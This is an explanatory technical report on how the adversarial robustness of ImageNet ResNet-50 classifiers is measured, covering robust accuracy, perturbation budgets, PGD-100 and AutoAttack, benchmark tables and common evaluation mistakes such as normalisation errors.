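# Measuring the adversarial robustness of ImageNet ResNet-50 models with PGD-100 and AutoAttack, and the limits of small evaluation subsets

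## What does robust accuracy measure?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine", to a picture. Someone who can inspect the inner workings of an ordinary classifier can usually make it return a wrong label by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. They have proposed many defences and judge most of them by robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly no matter how an attacker alters them within a fixed limit.

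ImageNet is the usual test bed for photographs. Its validation set, which in practice serves as the test set, contains 50,000 images in 1,000 categories (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*). The usual model is ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers and around 25 million weights. In the model table of RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list a ResNet-50 with ordinary training at 76.52% accuracy on unmodified images and 0.00% under attack.

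ResNet-50 probably became a common test model for historical reasons more than for any special property. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) observed that researchers had studied robust training extensively on ResNets and on low-resolution datasets, but knew much less about ImageNet. When *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) introduced its benchmark, every downloadable model in it was a ResNet or a widened variant. Several groups had by then released robust ResNet-50s, so anyone with a new attack or defence had something to compare it with.

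### The definition

A robustness score is meaningful only with a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and may change. This report considers white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. The attacker may change every colour value of every pixel by at most a perturbation budget ε, usually 4/255 or 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. The size of a perturbation δ is therefore its largest absolute change to any colour value, which is its L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞.

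For a classifier f, let f(x)_c be the score it gives to class c on image x, and let y be the correct label. Robust accuracy is then

$$R(f,\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c=y\ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\big\}\Big].$$

The expression in curly brackets is a condition on one image, and the indicator **1** equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The expectation averages over images. On the ImageNet validation set, robust accuracy is therefore the number of images for which no permitted perturbation causes an error, divided by 50,000.

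An image scores zero if any perturbation in the permitted range makes the model misclassify it, however rare such perturbations are. In tests with fog, blur or random noise, by contrast, researchers average accuracy over the corruptions. The permitted range includes the zero perturbation, so an image that the model already gets wrong counts as a failure, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, the share of unmodified images classified correctly. All mistakes count equally, so an attack that changes the prediction from one breed of terrier to another counts as much as one that changes it from a terrier to a truck.

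The definition leaves out any change outside the budget. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) discusses attacks that recolour a background wall or alter an object's texture, which can fool a classifier while far exceeding any small L-infinity budget. The six such attacks it tested with 346 participants did not produce imperceptible changes, but a model's score at 4/255 still cannot be used to predict how well it would withstand them. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-limited perturbations a necessary but not sufficient form of robustness, which seems right.

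The score also depends on the images and labels used. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for robustness and measured its clean accuracy, which was 66.1% on the validation set but 53.0% on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 newly collected images. With revised labels that allow for several objects in one picture, the model scored 73.7%. From here on, "true robust accuracy" means robust accuracy on the 50,000 validation images with their original labels.

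### Why attacks give only an upper bound

Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a ResNet-50. At the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, an image has 150,528 colour values, and the attacker may change all of them at once. Deciding whether any combination of changes within the budget causes an error is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, and existing exact methods do not scale to large models. Certification methods prove for some images that no adversarial example exists, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues left these methods out of their benchmark because the bound is often far below the true value.

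The remaining option is to attack the model and count the images it still classifies correctly. An attack that finds an adversarial example proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack may mean either that no such example exists or that the search was too weak. The share still classified correctly is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy for the images tested. Running a second attack and counting an image as broken if either attack succeeds can only tighten this bound.

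### Attack error and sampling error

The words "on the images tested" hide another difficulty, since strong attacks are slow and most ImageNet evaluations use a small part of the validation set. Let S be the evaluation subset, R_S the true robust accuracy on S, M_S the score that the attacks produce on S, and R the true robust accuracy on the full set. Then

$$M_S \;=\; R \;+\; \underbrace{(M_S-R_S)}_{\text{attack error}} \;+\; \underbrace{(R_S-R)}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

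This is an identity, with no assumption behind it, and it is useful because the errors behave so differently.

Attack error is the share of images in S for which an adversarial example exists within the budget but the attack failed to find one. A share cannot be negative, so attack error can only raise the score. This assumes the attack stays within its budget. A bug that lets it exceed the budget would lower the score, which is why attack software often prints the largest change it made. Only a better attack can remove attack error, because the share of missed images stays about the same as the sample grows. An attack that misses 5 vulnerable images in every 100 will miss about 25 out of 500 and about 2,500 out of 50,000, so the score is about 5 points too high in both cases.

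Sampling error comes from which images are in S, so a better attack does not reduce it. It can make the model look more or less robust. If S is drawn at random, the error averages to zero over many draws and tends to shrink as S grows. It is zero when S is the whole validation set.

A small demonstration in the documentation of the RobustBench software contains both errors at once. Croce and colleagues take 50 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, and a robust model with a budget of 8/255. A simple gradient-based attack leaves 29 of the 50 images correctly classified, or 58.0%. Two stronger attacks leave 26, or 52.0%. The benchmark's own figure for this model, from a full evaluation, is 59.53%. Taking 52.0% and 59.53% as stand-ins for the true values on the 50 images and on the full test set, the simple attack's score breaks down as

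58.0 = 59.53 + 6.0 − 7.53.

The weak attack missed at least three vulnerable images, which raised the measured robust accuracy, but the 50 images were harder than average, which lowered it, so the two errors nearly cancelled. Someone comparing the results only with the benchmark figure would have concluded that the weak attack was more accurate.

Attack error can be much larger than this. Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 defence. Croce and colleagues obtained 18.50% with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. When they restarted one of the four 30 times instead of once, they obtained 7.40%, which is still only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

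### Adversarial training and the public ResNet-50 checkpoints

The main way to obtain a model with robust accuracy well above zero is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples generated during training. With weights w and a loss function L that is large when the model is wrong, the training problem is

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\hat{x},y;w)\Big].$$

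The inner maximisation searches for the worst permitted version of each image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to do well on it. Computing the exact maximum is as infeasible in training as in testing, so practitioners approximate it with a few steps of an attack. Liu and colleagues used three steps of size 2ε/3, which together are just enough to cross the permitted range.

Those attack steps add to the computation that every training batch already requires, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) names the demand for computation as the main obstacle to larger runs. Most evaluations therefore start from published weights, or checkpoints. Three robust ResNet-50s appear throughout the literature. Engstrom and colleagues released one in 2019 with their *Robustness* software library. Salman and colleagues released another in 2020 with *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet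 Models Transfer Better?*, a study of how well robust models adapt to new tasks. Liu and colleagues trained the third, referred to here as the ARES model, for their benchmark, ARES-Bench. All three groups trained at 4/255. A test at 8/255 therefore uses twice the perturbation these models were trained on, and a low score there doesn't show that the training failed.

Any error in these checkpoints' clean accuracies comes only from sampling, because measuring clean accuracy involves no attack. The ARES-Bench evaluation measured clean accuracy on the full validation set and ran its attacks on 1,000 random images, while RobustBench uses 5,000 images for both.

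| ResNet-50 checkpoint | Clean accuracy, all 50,000 images | Clean accuracy, RobustBench's 5,000 | Clean accuracy, ARES-Bench's 1,000 | Robust accuracy at 4/255, RobustBench's 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | 62.9% | 62.56% | 63.4% | 29.22% |
| Salman and colleagues | 64.2% | 64.02% | 65.5% | 34.96% |
| ARES model | 66.1% | not listed | 67.0% | not listed |

The 1,000-image subset is too easy by 0.5 to 1.3 points, and the 5,000-image subset is too hard by 0.2 to 0.3 points. Software may explain part of the gap on the 5,000 images, since different library versions can shift clean accuracy there by up to 0.16 points. Within each subset, the gap is in the same direction for all the models, as expected when they are tested on the same images.

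The table also shows what a robust accuracy of 35% consists of. Out of every 100 images, the Salman model gets about 36 wrong without an attack and another 29 wrong under attack, which leaves 35 that it still classifies correctly. Adversarial training accounts for some of the 36 errors, since the ordinary ResNet-50 gets only 23 or 24 images wrong without an attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinarily trained models of matching architecture and found an average loss of 8.52 points of clean accuracy. The Salman model loses 12.5 points.

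### The RobustBench protocol and its ImageNet table

RobustBench standardises choices that otherwise vary between publications. For L-infinity robustness on ImageNet, it uses AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255 on a fixed set of 5,000 images, which the organisers drew at random from the validation set and have listed publicly. They run the evaluation themselves and admit only the kinds of models on which standard attacks tend to work. Models may resize and crop images in their own way, and the same budget applies at any resolution.

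Croce and colleagues repeated the evaluation of a robust ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with four random seeds. Robust accuracy averaged 25.31%, with a standard deviation of 0.010 points. One image out of 5,000 accounts for 0.02 points, so the runs hardly differed. All four runs used the same attack on the same images, so the standard deviation reflects only the randomness inside AutoAttack. The score's uncertainty also includes attack error and sampling error.

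Croce and colleagues' ImageNet table, which accompanies the software, is undated, but its newest entry is a preprint from September 2024. The top model is a Swin-L trained with a method called MIMIR, at 59.68%. Swin-L is a Transformer, a more recent type of network, with roughly eight times as many weights as a ResNet-50. The Salman ResNet-50, the usual test model, is 25th of 30 with 34.96%, almost 25 points behind the leader. The Engstrom ResNet-50 is 27th with 29.22%. Another robust ResNet-50, which Wong and colleagues trained in 2020 with a method designed to use little compute, is 28th with 26.24%. The undefended ResNet-50 is last.

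However, which model ranks first depends on the score used. The RobustBench website lists the AutoAttack score separately from the best-known score, which is the lowest that any evaluation has produced. The software's table uses the best-known score. In July 2026 Bunzel recorded 62.12% under AutoAttack for another Swin-L, with an add-on called MeanSparse. That score would rank it first, but its best-known score of 58.92% ranks it third. AutoAttack's attack error on this model is therefore at least 3.2 points.

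The ranking seems to have changed little since then, as the newest ImageNet models in Bunzel's snapshot also date from 2024. Researchers still use these checkpoints. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), from November, tests 17 of them at 4/255 on the 1,000 images from ARES-Bench. The table ranks only models that RobustBench has evaluated, so it leaves out, for example, the models from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*.

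## What does a perturbation budget of 8/255 allow?

An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most software divides these numbers by 255 before passing the image to a network. A budget of 8/255 is therefore eight levels, or about 3% of the range from darkest to brightest. In a 224 by 224 image, the attacker may independently raise or lower each of the 150,528 values by up to eight levels.

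Take a pixel with red 250, green 120 and blue 3. Green may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Red could in principle go from 242 to 258, but no image can hold a value above 255, so the attack has to clip the range to 242–255. Blue runs into the other end of the scale, which leaves 0–11. For a value x on the 0-to-1 scale, the permitted range is

$$\big[\max(0,\,x-\varepsilon),\ \min(1,\,x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

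If each channel is limited to whole levels, the attacker can choose among 14 × 17 × 12 = 2,856 colours for this pixel at 8/255, and 9 × 9 × 8 = 648 at 4/255.

The L-infinity norm records only the largest single change, so it takes no account of how many values change. The Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, does. If all d values move by the full ε, it equals

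$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{d\,\varepsilon^2}=\varepsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

At 8/255, the L2 norm of a perturbation can be at most 0.0314 × 388 ≈ 12.2 for a 224 by 224 image, where 388 is the square root of the number of colour values. For a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, the maximum is 0.0314 × 55.4 ≈ 1.7. Clipping makes the actual maximum slightly smaller for most images.

Some evaluations limit the Euclidean norm instead. MadryLab's *robustness* library, released by Engstrom and colleagues, includes an ImageNet model trained with a Euclidean limit of 3.0. An L-infinity attack at 8/255 can make a change with about four times that Euclidean norm. But an attack within the Euclidean limit can turn three pixels from black to white, which an 8/255 limit forbids. Each limit therefore allows changes that the other forbids, and a score under one can't be converted into a score under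 the other.

The maximum is seven times larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 because an ImageNet input has 49 times as many values. A simple linear score, Σwᵢxᵢ, shows why more values help the attacker. Moving every value by ε in the most harmful direction changes the score by εΣ|wᵢ|, and each additional value adds a term to the sum. Singh and colleagues also note that a larger input gives the attacker more power when the L-infinity budget is fixed. But a larger input can also help the classifier, and their measurements show both effects. They tested a ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network with about 89 million weights, which they had trained at 224 by 224 pixels. At 4/255, enlarging the input to 256 by 256 raised robust accuracy from 56.1% to 57.3%. At 8/255, enlarging it to 320 by 320 lowered robust accuracy from 30.4% to 27.9%.

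### Why CIFAR-10 uses 8/255 and ImageNet 4/255

Croce and colleagues took both of RobustBench's budgets from earlier work, on the principle that no permitted change should alter the correct label. Very large budgets would violate that principle, but 4/255 isn't the only ImageNet budget that satisfies it. Singh and colleagues call 4/255 the standard budget for ImageNet and add that larger changes might still be imperceptible.

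*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) lists three early ImageNet defences with an intended budget of 16/255. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019), which searched for robust network designs, used 4/255 on ImageNet, following "free" adversarial training, a method that reduces the computation needed for robust training.

The smaller budget probably became standard because ImageNet is much harder than CIFAR-10, and a benchmark can't be used to compare models if most of them score close to zero. The third-ranked CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench reaches 71.59% at 8/255. The best ImageNet model that Singh and colleagues trained for 8/255 reached 33.2% at that budget, and robust ResNet-50s score about 20% or less.

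### ResNet-50 scores at both budgets

Every perturbation that 4/255 permits is also permitted at 8/255, so a model's true robust accuracy at 8/255 can never exceed its robust accuracy at 4/255. How far it falls depends on the model. MadryLab publishes scores for three ResNet-50s under PGD-100, a gradient-based search of 100 steps:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
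|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 76.13% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 4/255 | 62.42% | 33.38% | 12.73% | 1.37% |
| 8/255 | 47.91% | 33.03% | 19.52% | 4.82% |

The two robust models score almost the same at 4/255 but nearly seven points apart at 8/255, so a score at one budget can't be converted into a score at the other. Training with the larger budget also lowered clean accuracy by 14.5 points without improving the score at 4/255. MadryLab did not tune the training settings and expects that tuning could add a few points.

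Salman and colleagues obtained better clean accuracy in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). They trained ResNet-50s at five budgets, and clean accuracy fell as the budget grew: 73.73% at 0.5/255, 72.05% at 1/255, 69.10% at 2/255, 63.86% at 4/255 and 54.53% at 8/255. The 4/255 model scores 34.96% on RobustBench against attacks at 4/255, and Singh and colleagues list 19.7% for the 8/255 model against attacks at 8/255. The 8/255 model faced perturbations twice as large, so its lower score doesn't show that it is the weaker defence.

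The source of the weights needs checking even when two results use the same budget. Singh and colleagues list 33.18% robust accuracy at 4/255 for a ResNet-50 that they attribute to Salman and colleagues, about 1.8 points below RobustBench's figure on the same 5,000 images. The clean accuracy they list is 1.9 points higher than RobustBench's, so the two evaluations probably used different weights.

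### Scale mistakes

The most damaging mistake comes from normalisation. Before the first layer, most ImageNet networks subtract a mean m from each colour value and divide by a standard deviation s:

$$z=\frac{x-m}{s}.$$

Liu and colleagues give the usual standard deviations for normalisation as 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. Normalisation divides by the channel's standard deviation s, so a change of δ in the pixel value becomes δ/s in the normalised value. If an attack program receives normalised images and limits the change there to 8/255, the picture itself changes by at most 8 × 0.229 ≈ 1.8 levels in red, and about the same in green and blue. An evaluator who reports this as a budget of 8/255 has therefore tested a budget of about 1.8/255.

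Under AutoAttack at 224 by 224 pixels, Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B scored 66.9% at 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255, 43.8% at 6/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. An evaluator who made the normalisation mistake would test a budget below 2/255 and, with the same attack, report at least 66.9% instead of the correct 30.4%. The excess of more than 36 points would be attack error, because the attack never searched most of the permitted range.

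The simplest remedy is to make normalisation the first layer of the model, so that the attack works on values from 0 to 1. Otherwise the limit has to be ε/s, where s is the channel's standard deviation. At 8/255, this is 0.137 for red, 0.140 for green and 0.139 for blue. The evaluator should also convert the finished images back to pixel values before measuring the largest change, because the faulty attack appears to use exactly 8/255 when measured in normalised units.

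Clipping can also go wrong after normalisation. With the usual red mean of 0.485, normalised red values run from about −2.12 to 2.25. A program that clips them to the range from 0 to 1 forces every red value to lie between levels 124 and 182. Many values then move by far more than eight levels, and the measured score drops for reasons unrelated to the budget.

Mixing up the two pixel scales has more obvious effects. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the attack uses ε = 8/255, each value can change by only about a thirtieth of a level. If they run from 0 to 1 and the attack uses ε = 8, the attack can turn the image into any other image. A robust accuracy close to clean accuracy, or exactly zero for a model with robust training, is a good reason to check the units.

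Rounded budgets do less harm. RobustBench marks one leaderboard entry as using 0.031, which is about 7.9/255. *When NAS Meets Robustness* writes 4/255 as 0.015, which is about 3.8/255. The ConvNeXt-B lost 13.4 points between 6/255 and 8/255, or 6.7 points per 1/255, so using 0.031 for 8/255 would raise its score by about 0.6 points. Using 0.015 for 4/255 would raise it by about 1 point. These are rough estimates for one model, but smaller differences can decide close rankings. The entry with the 0.031 budget is only 0.02 points ahead of the next one.

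Attacks usually compute with fractions of a level, but image files store whole levels. If an attack moves a green value from 120 to 127.6, saving the picture in a lossless format rounds it to 128. Rounding to the nearest level can't break the budget if the original values and the budget are whole numbers of levels, because the ends of the permitted range are then whole levels too. A budget of 0.031 is 7.905 levels, so a permitted shift of 7.9 levels rounds to 8 and exceeds it. Some programs drop the fraction instead of rounding, so a tiny numerical error that puts a value just below 112 can turn it into 111, which is nine levels below the original 120 and exceeds a budget of eight.

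Rounding may also undo an attack, because it can shift each value by up to half a level. If the altered image had barely crossed the classifier's decision boundary, the saved version may be classified correctly again. Half a level is a sixteenth of an 8/255 budget but half of a 1/255 budget, so the effect should matter most in tests with very small budgets. To measure attacks on stored files, an evaluator should round the images before classifying them. The usual ImageNet evaluations allow fractional values, which gives the attacker slightly more freedom than a stored file would.

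### Robustness curves

Because one budget gives only one point, Dong and colleagues proposed plotting accuracy against the budget. For each image i, let rᵢ be the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds, with rᵢ = 0 if the model gets the unmodified image wrong. The height of the curve at ε is the share of images whose smallest successful budget is larger than ε:

$$\hat R(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{r_i>\varepsilon\}.$$

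The curve starts at clean accuracy and never rises as the budget grows. Liu and colleagues find each rᵢ by binary search. They attack at a middle budget, then try a smaller one if the attack succeeded or a larger one if it failed. On a range of 16 levels, five steps locate rᵢ to within half a level. Each step runs the attack again, so a full curve takes several times as much computation as a single score. The curve is an upper bound on robust accuracy, as is any score from an attack.

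Testing a few fixed budgets takes less compute. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) runs AutoAttack at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 to show how accuracy declines as the budget increases.

Robustness curves matter most when they cross, because which model is better then depends on the budget. Dong and colleagues compared 16 models, eight on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, and found that the order of two defences could change with the budget. Liu and colleagues found a clear case among ResNet-152s, which are deeper relatives of ResNet-50. One model, trained at 4/255, scored 46.7% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Another, which uses feature denoising and which they describe as trained at 16/255, scored 41.0%. At 8/255, the feature-denoising model does better.

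The training budget is probably the explanation, but the models also differ in design and training recipe, so this pair can't isolate its effect. The appendix to the same study gives the feature-denoising model's training budget as 8/255, while Dong and colleagues list 16/255. Both are larger than 4/255, so the explanation still holds. MadryLab's two robust ResNet-50s are a cleaner comparison because they share an architecture and training settings, and their curves cross between 4/255 and 8/255.

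Liu and colleagues found that models trained at the same budget had robustness curves that mostly followed the same trend and were often nearly parallel. A single score at 4/255 is therefore a reasonable way to compare two models that were both trained at 4/255, but a poor way to compare models trained at different budgets. Comparing single scores across studies can mislead for the same reason. Two earlier benchmarks disagreed about whether Transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, and Liu and colleagues attribute the conflict to the benchmarks' different budgets.

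### Is 8/255 unrealistically strong?

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argued that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so heavily that a simple detector could catch nearly all of them, so such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. They also argued that results on small CIFAR-10 images don't carry over to larger ones.

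Their detector uses a Fourier transform to break an image into patterns of different fineness. It then feeds the strength of each pattern to a standard classifier, such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. One version of the detector uses only the input image, while the other also uses the internal activations of the network under attack. They then counted the attacks that both fooled the network and went undetected.

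On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, and the image-only random forest detected every attack. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, the detector missed 0.67% of the attacks. On the same pictures, it missed far more of the images from two attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the network, about 52% for DeepFool and 41% for Carlini–Wagner. It also missed more AutoAttack images at smaller budgets, 17% at 4/255 and 47% at 1/255, which is close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. With access to the network's activations, the detector still caught about 93% of the attacks at 1/255.

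These detection rates look less impressive once false alarms are counted. Lorenz and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms. If the test sets held equal numbers of clean and attacked images, as seems likely from their figures, the image-only detector that missed 0.67% of attacks on the 128-pixel pictures also flagged about 33% of the clean ones, which few applications could tolerate. The detector that used the network's activations had a false-alarm rate of about 3% at 8/255 but about 38% at 1/255.

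The choice of target model matters even more. Lorenz and colleagues attacked WideResNet-28-10s, a wider type of ResNet, that had not been trained for robustness. Such networks fail under tiny changes. On the 128-pixel ImageNet pictures, AutoAttack succeeded on at least 98% of images even at half a level. An attack at 8/255 is clearly excessive against these networks, and attacks that seek the smallest change are harder to detect. Against an adversarially trained model, many images have no adversarial example that small, so every attack has to make larger changes on those images. The experiments therefore can't show how detectable a successful attack on a robust ResNet-50 would be.

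Lorenz and colleagues go further and suggest that AutoAttack pushes images "beyond reasonable class boundaries", even at smaller budgets. Their evidence doesn't show this, because a detector can pick up a faint regular pattern in a photograph of a dog that everyone still sees as a dog. Robust accuracy tests whether the classifier also keeps its answer under the worst such change, so it measures stability even if no one would ever carry out the attack. Croce and colleagues note that robustness to small perturbations has uses outside security, for example in transfer learning, where a model trained on one task is the starting point for another. The objection is stronger against treating a score at 8/255 as a forecast of how often real attacks will succeed.

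Under the white-box assumption, as Dong and colleagues define it, the attacker knows the defence mechanism and designs the attack to evade it. Such an attacker could search for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. Lorenz and colleagues ran AutoAttack without trying to avoid detection, so their detection rates are upper bounds on the rates against an attacker who does try, just as robust accuracy under a fixed attack is an upper bound on accuracy under stronger attacks.

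## How does a 100-step PGD attack work, and when does it fail?

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, searches for an adversarial example by altering an image in small steps, each meant to increase the classifier's error. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) called it the most popular white-box attack. PGD usually tries to maximise the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The name "descent" is slightly misleading because the attack increases the loss that training reduces.

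One run on an image x with label y goes as follows:

1. Add a random change between −ε and ε to every colour value.
2. Run the model on the altered image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step size α, upwards if its gradient is positive and downwards if it is negative.
4. Project the result onto the budget: if a value is now more than ε from the original, return it to the limit.
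5. Clip all values to the range from 0 to 1.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the attack has made 100 updates.

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the update as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t}L(f(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big),$$

where Π performs the projection and, here, the clipping too. Suppose a green value is 120 on the 0-to-255 scale, the budget is eight levels and the step is two. If the random start puts the value at 125 and the gradient stays positive, the first step takes it to 127. The second would take it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128.

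The attack uses only the sign of the gradient because of the L-infinity budget. Over a small step, the loss is almost linear, like the score in the previous section, with the gradient entries as the weights. It therefore rises most when every value moves by the full α in the direction of its gradient's sign. A value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient, but a value whose gradient is exactly zero doesn't move.

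### Why a deep network needs more than one step

For a linear classifier, one step can be enough. Take a model with three inputs and the score

$$s=2x_1-x_2+0.5x_3-0.6,$$

which gives the correct label when s is positive. At x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) the score is 0.3. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker lowers the first and third inputs and raises the second, which gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.5) and a score of −0.05. The label is now wrong. No permitted change can lower the score further, because each input has already moved as far as it may in its harmful direction. Changing only the most influential input would have left the score at 0.1 and the label correct.

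This attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε from the original image in the direction of the gradient's sign. It finds the optimum for a linear model because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes with the image, so a direction that raises the loss at the original image may lower it a few pixel levels away.

FGSM takes a single step the size of the whole budget, so it can overshoot the point where the loss is highest. Suppose that changing a single input by δ, measured in units of the budget, changes the loss by δ − δ². The gradient is positive at δ = 0, so FGSM moves to δ = 1, where the loss is the same as at the start. Two steps of 0.25 reach δ = 0.5, where the loss is highest.

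In the same example, a fixed step size can keep the attack from reaching δ = 0.5, no matter how many steps it takes. From a random start at δ = 0.1, steps of 0.25 take it to 0.35 and then 0.6. The gradient is negative at 0.6, so the attack returns to 0.35 and alternates between those two points for the rest of the run.

### Step size, restarts and the choice of image

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of the paths that PGD takes, uses a step size of a quarter of the budget ε, which it describes as consistent with common practice. At that size, a pixel value can move from its original level to the limit in four steps, and the other 96 steps of PGD-100 can only search within the permitted range. If the step size is smaller than ε/50, 100 steps cannot move a value from one end of its range to the other.

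Croce and Hein ran PGD with 100 steps and five restarts at three step sizes. Their targets included the Engstrom ResNet-50 on ImageNet and three CIFAR-10 defences: the "free" adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues, a network by Mustafa and colleagues, and one of two networks by Wang and Zhang. The table gives the robust accuracy under each attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

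| Model under attack | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues, ImageNet | 31.5% | 31.4% | 34.0% |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% |
| Mustafa and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 69.63% | 69.10% | 61.03% |

A step of 2ε moves every value with a nonzero gradient to one end of its range, so the attack can't make fine adjustments. This weakens the attack on the first two models, but 2ε is the best of the three step sizes on the last two. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences distort the gradients, so that very large steps work better because they make the attack resemble a partly guided random search. No single step size was best for all four models, and on the Mustafa network the choice changed the score by almost 13 points.

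Each restart repeats the whole run from a new random starting point, and an image counts as broken if any run succeeds. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, cites earlier work in which at least ten starting points were effective. Five restarts of PGD-100 need 500 gradient computations for every image that survives them all.

The evaluator must also decide which of the images along the path to test. Some programs return the last one. In the example with steps of 0.25, the last image would be at 0.35 after 99 steps and at 0.6 after 100, and the two have different losses. Other programs return the image with the highest loss, which is usually better but can still discard a success. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example with two altered versions of one CIFAR-10 picture:

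| Altered version | Probability of correct label | Highest probability of a wrong label | Cross-entropy loss | Attack succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | No |
| Second | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | Yes |

The first version has the higher loss, but the model labels it correctly. If both had appeared on one PGD path, a program that kept only the version with the highest loss would have reported that the attack failed. The safest rule, which follows from the definition of robust accuracy, is to check the predicted label after every update and count the image as broken if any of those labels is wrong.

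The name "PGD-100" specifies only the number of steps. To repeat the attack, an evaluator also needs the budget, the loss function, the step size, the method of choosing the starting point, the number of restarts and the rule for choosing the final image. *MemLoss* (2025), a study of adversarial training, gives most of these settings for one of its CIFAR-10 tests: a budget of 8/255, a step size of 0.01, 40 steps and five restarts.

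### Do more steps help?

Extra steps help at first, and then usually very little. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps against adversarially trained models for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They tried seven fixed step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100, with and without momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. The loss levelled off after a few steps except at the smallest step sizes, which did not give better results in the end. The loss also levelled off too low, since Auto-PGD, a version that reduces its own step size during the run, reached higher losses than PGD with momentum on all these models.

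Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, pushed PGD much further on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 that they had trained with their own defence. All these attacks had a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Steps per run | Runs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1,000 | 1 | 56.15% |
| PGD | 50 | 1,000 | 55.37% |
| GAMA-PGD | 100 | 1 | 51.40% |
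| AutoAttack | 100 | 20 | 50.88% |

The thousand short runs took up to 50,000 steps per image, 50 times as many as the single long run, and lowered the score by only 0.78 points. GAMA-PGD, which uses a different loss function, reached a score almost four points below that of the short runs in 100 steps. The PGD-1000 score is at least 5.3 points too high, and extra steps would probably not have corrected this.

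A plateau in robust accuracy shows only that PGD, with the chosen loss and step size, has stopped improving. *MemLoss* found that more steps and more restarts barely reduced the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model, and took this as a sign that the attack was close to its full strength and that the model's gradients were not masked. Addepalli and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their PGD results, but they also had stronger attacks to support it.

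Cross-entropy is one reason a plateau can be too high. The attack raises the loss by lowering p_y, the probability of the correct label, but the model's answer changes only when another label becomes more probable. With K labels, the model can be wrong only if p_y is at most 1/2 and must be wrong if p_y is below 1/K, so any loss between log 2 and log K is compatible with either a right or a wrong answer. That range is 0.69 to 2.30 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 0.69 to 6.91 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. An attack can use up its steps spreading probability over many wrong labels without making any of them the most probable.

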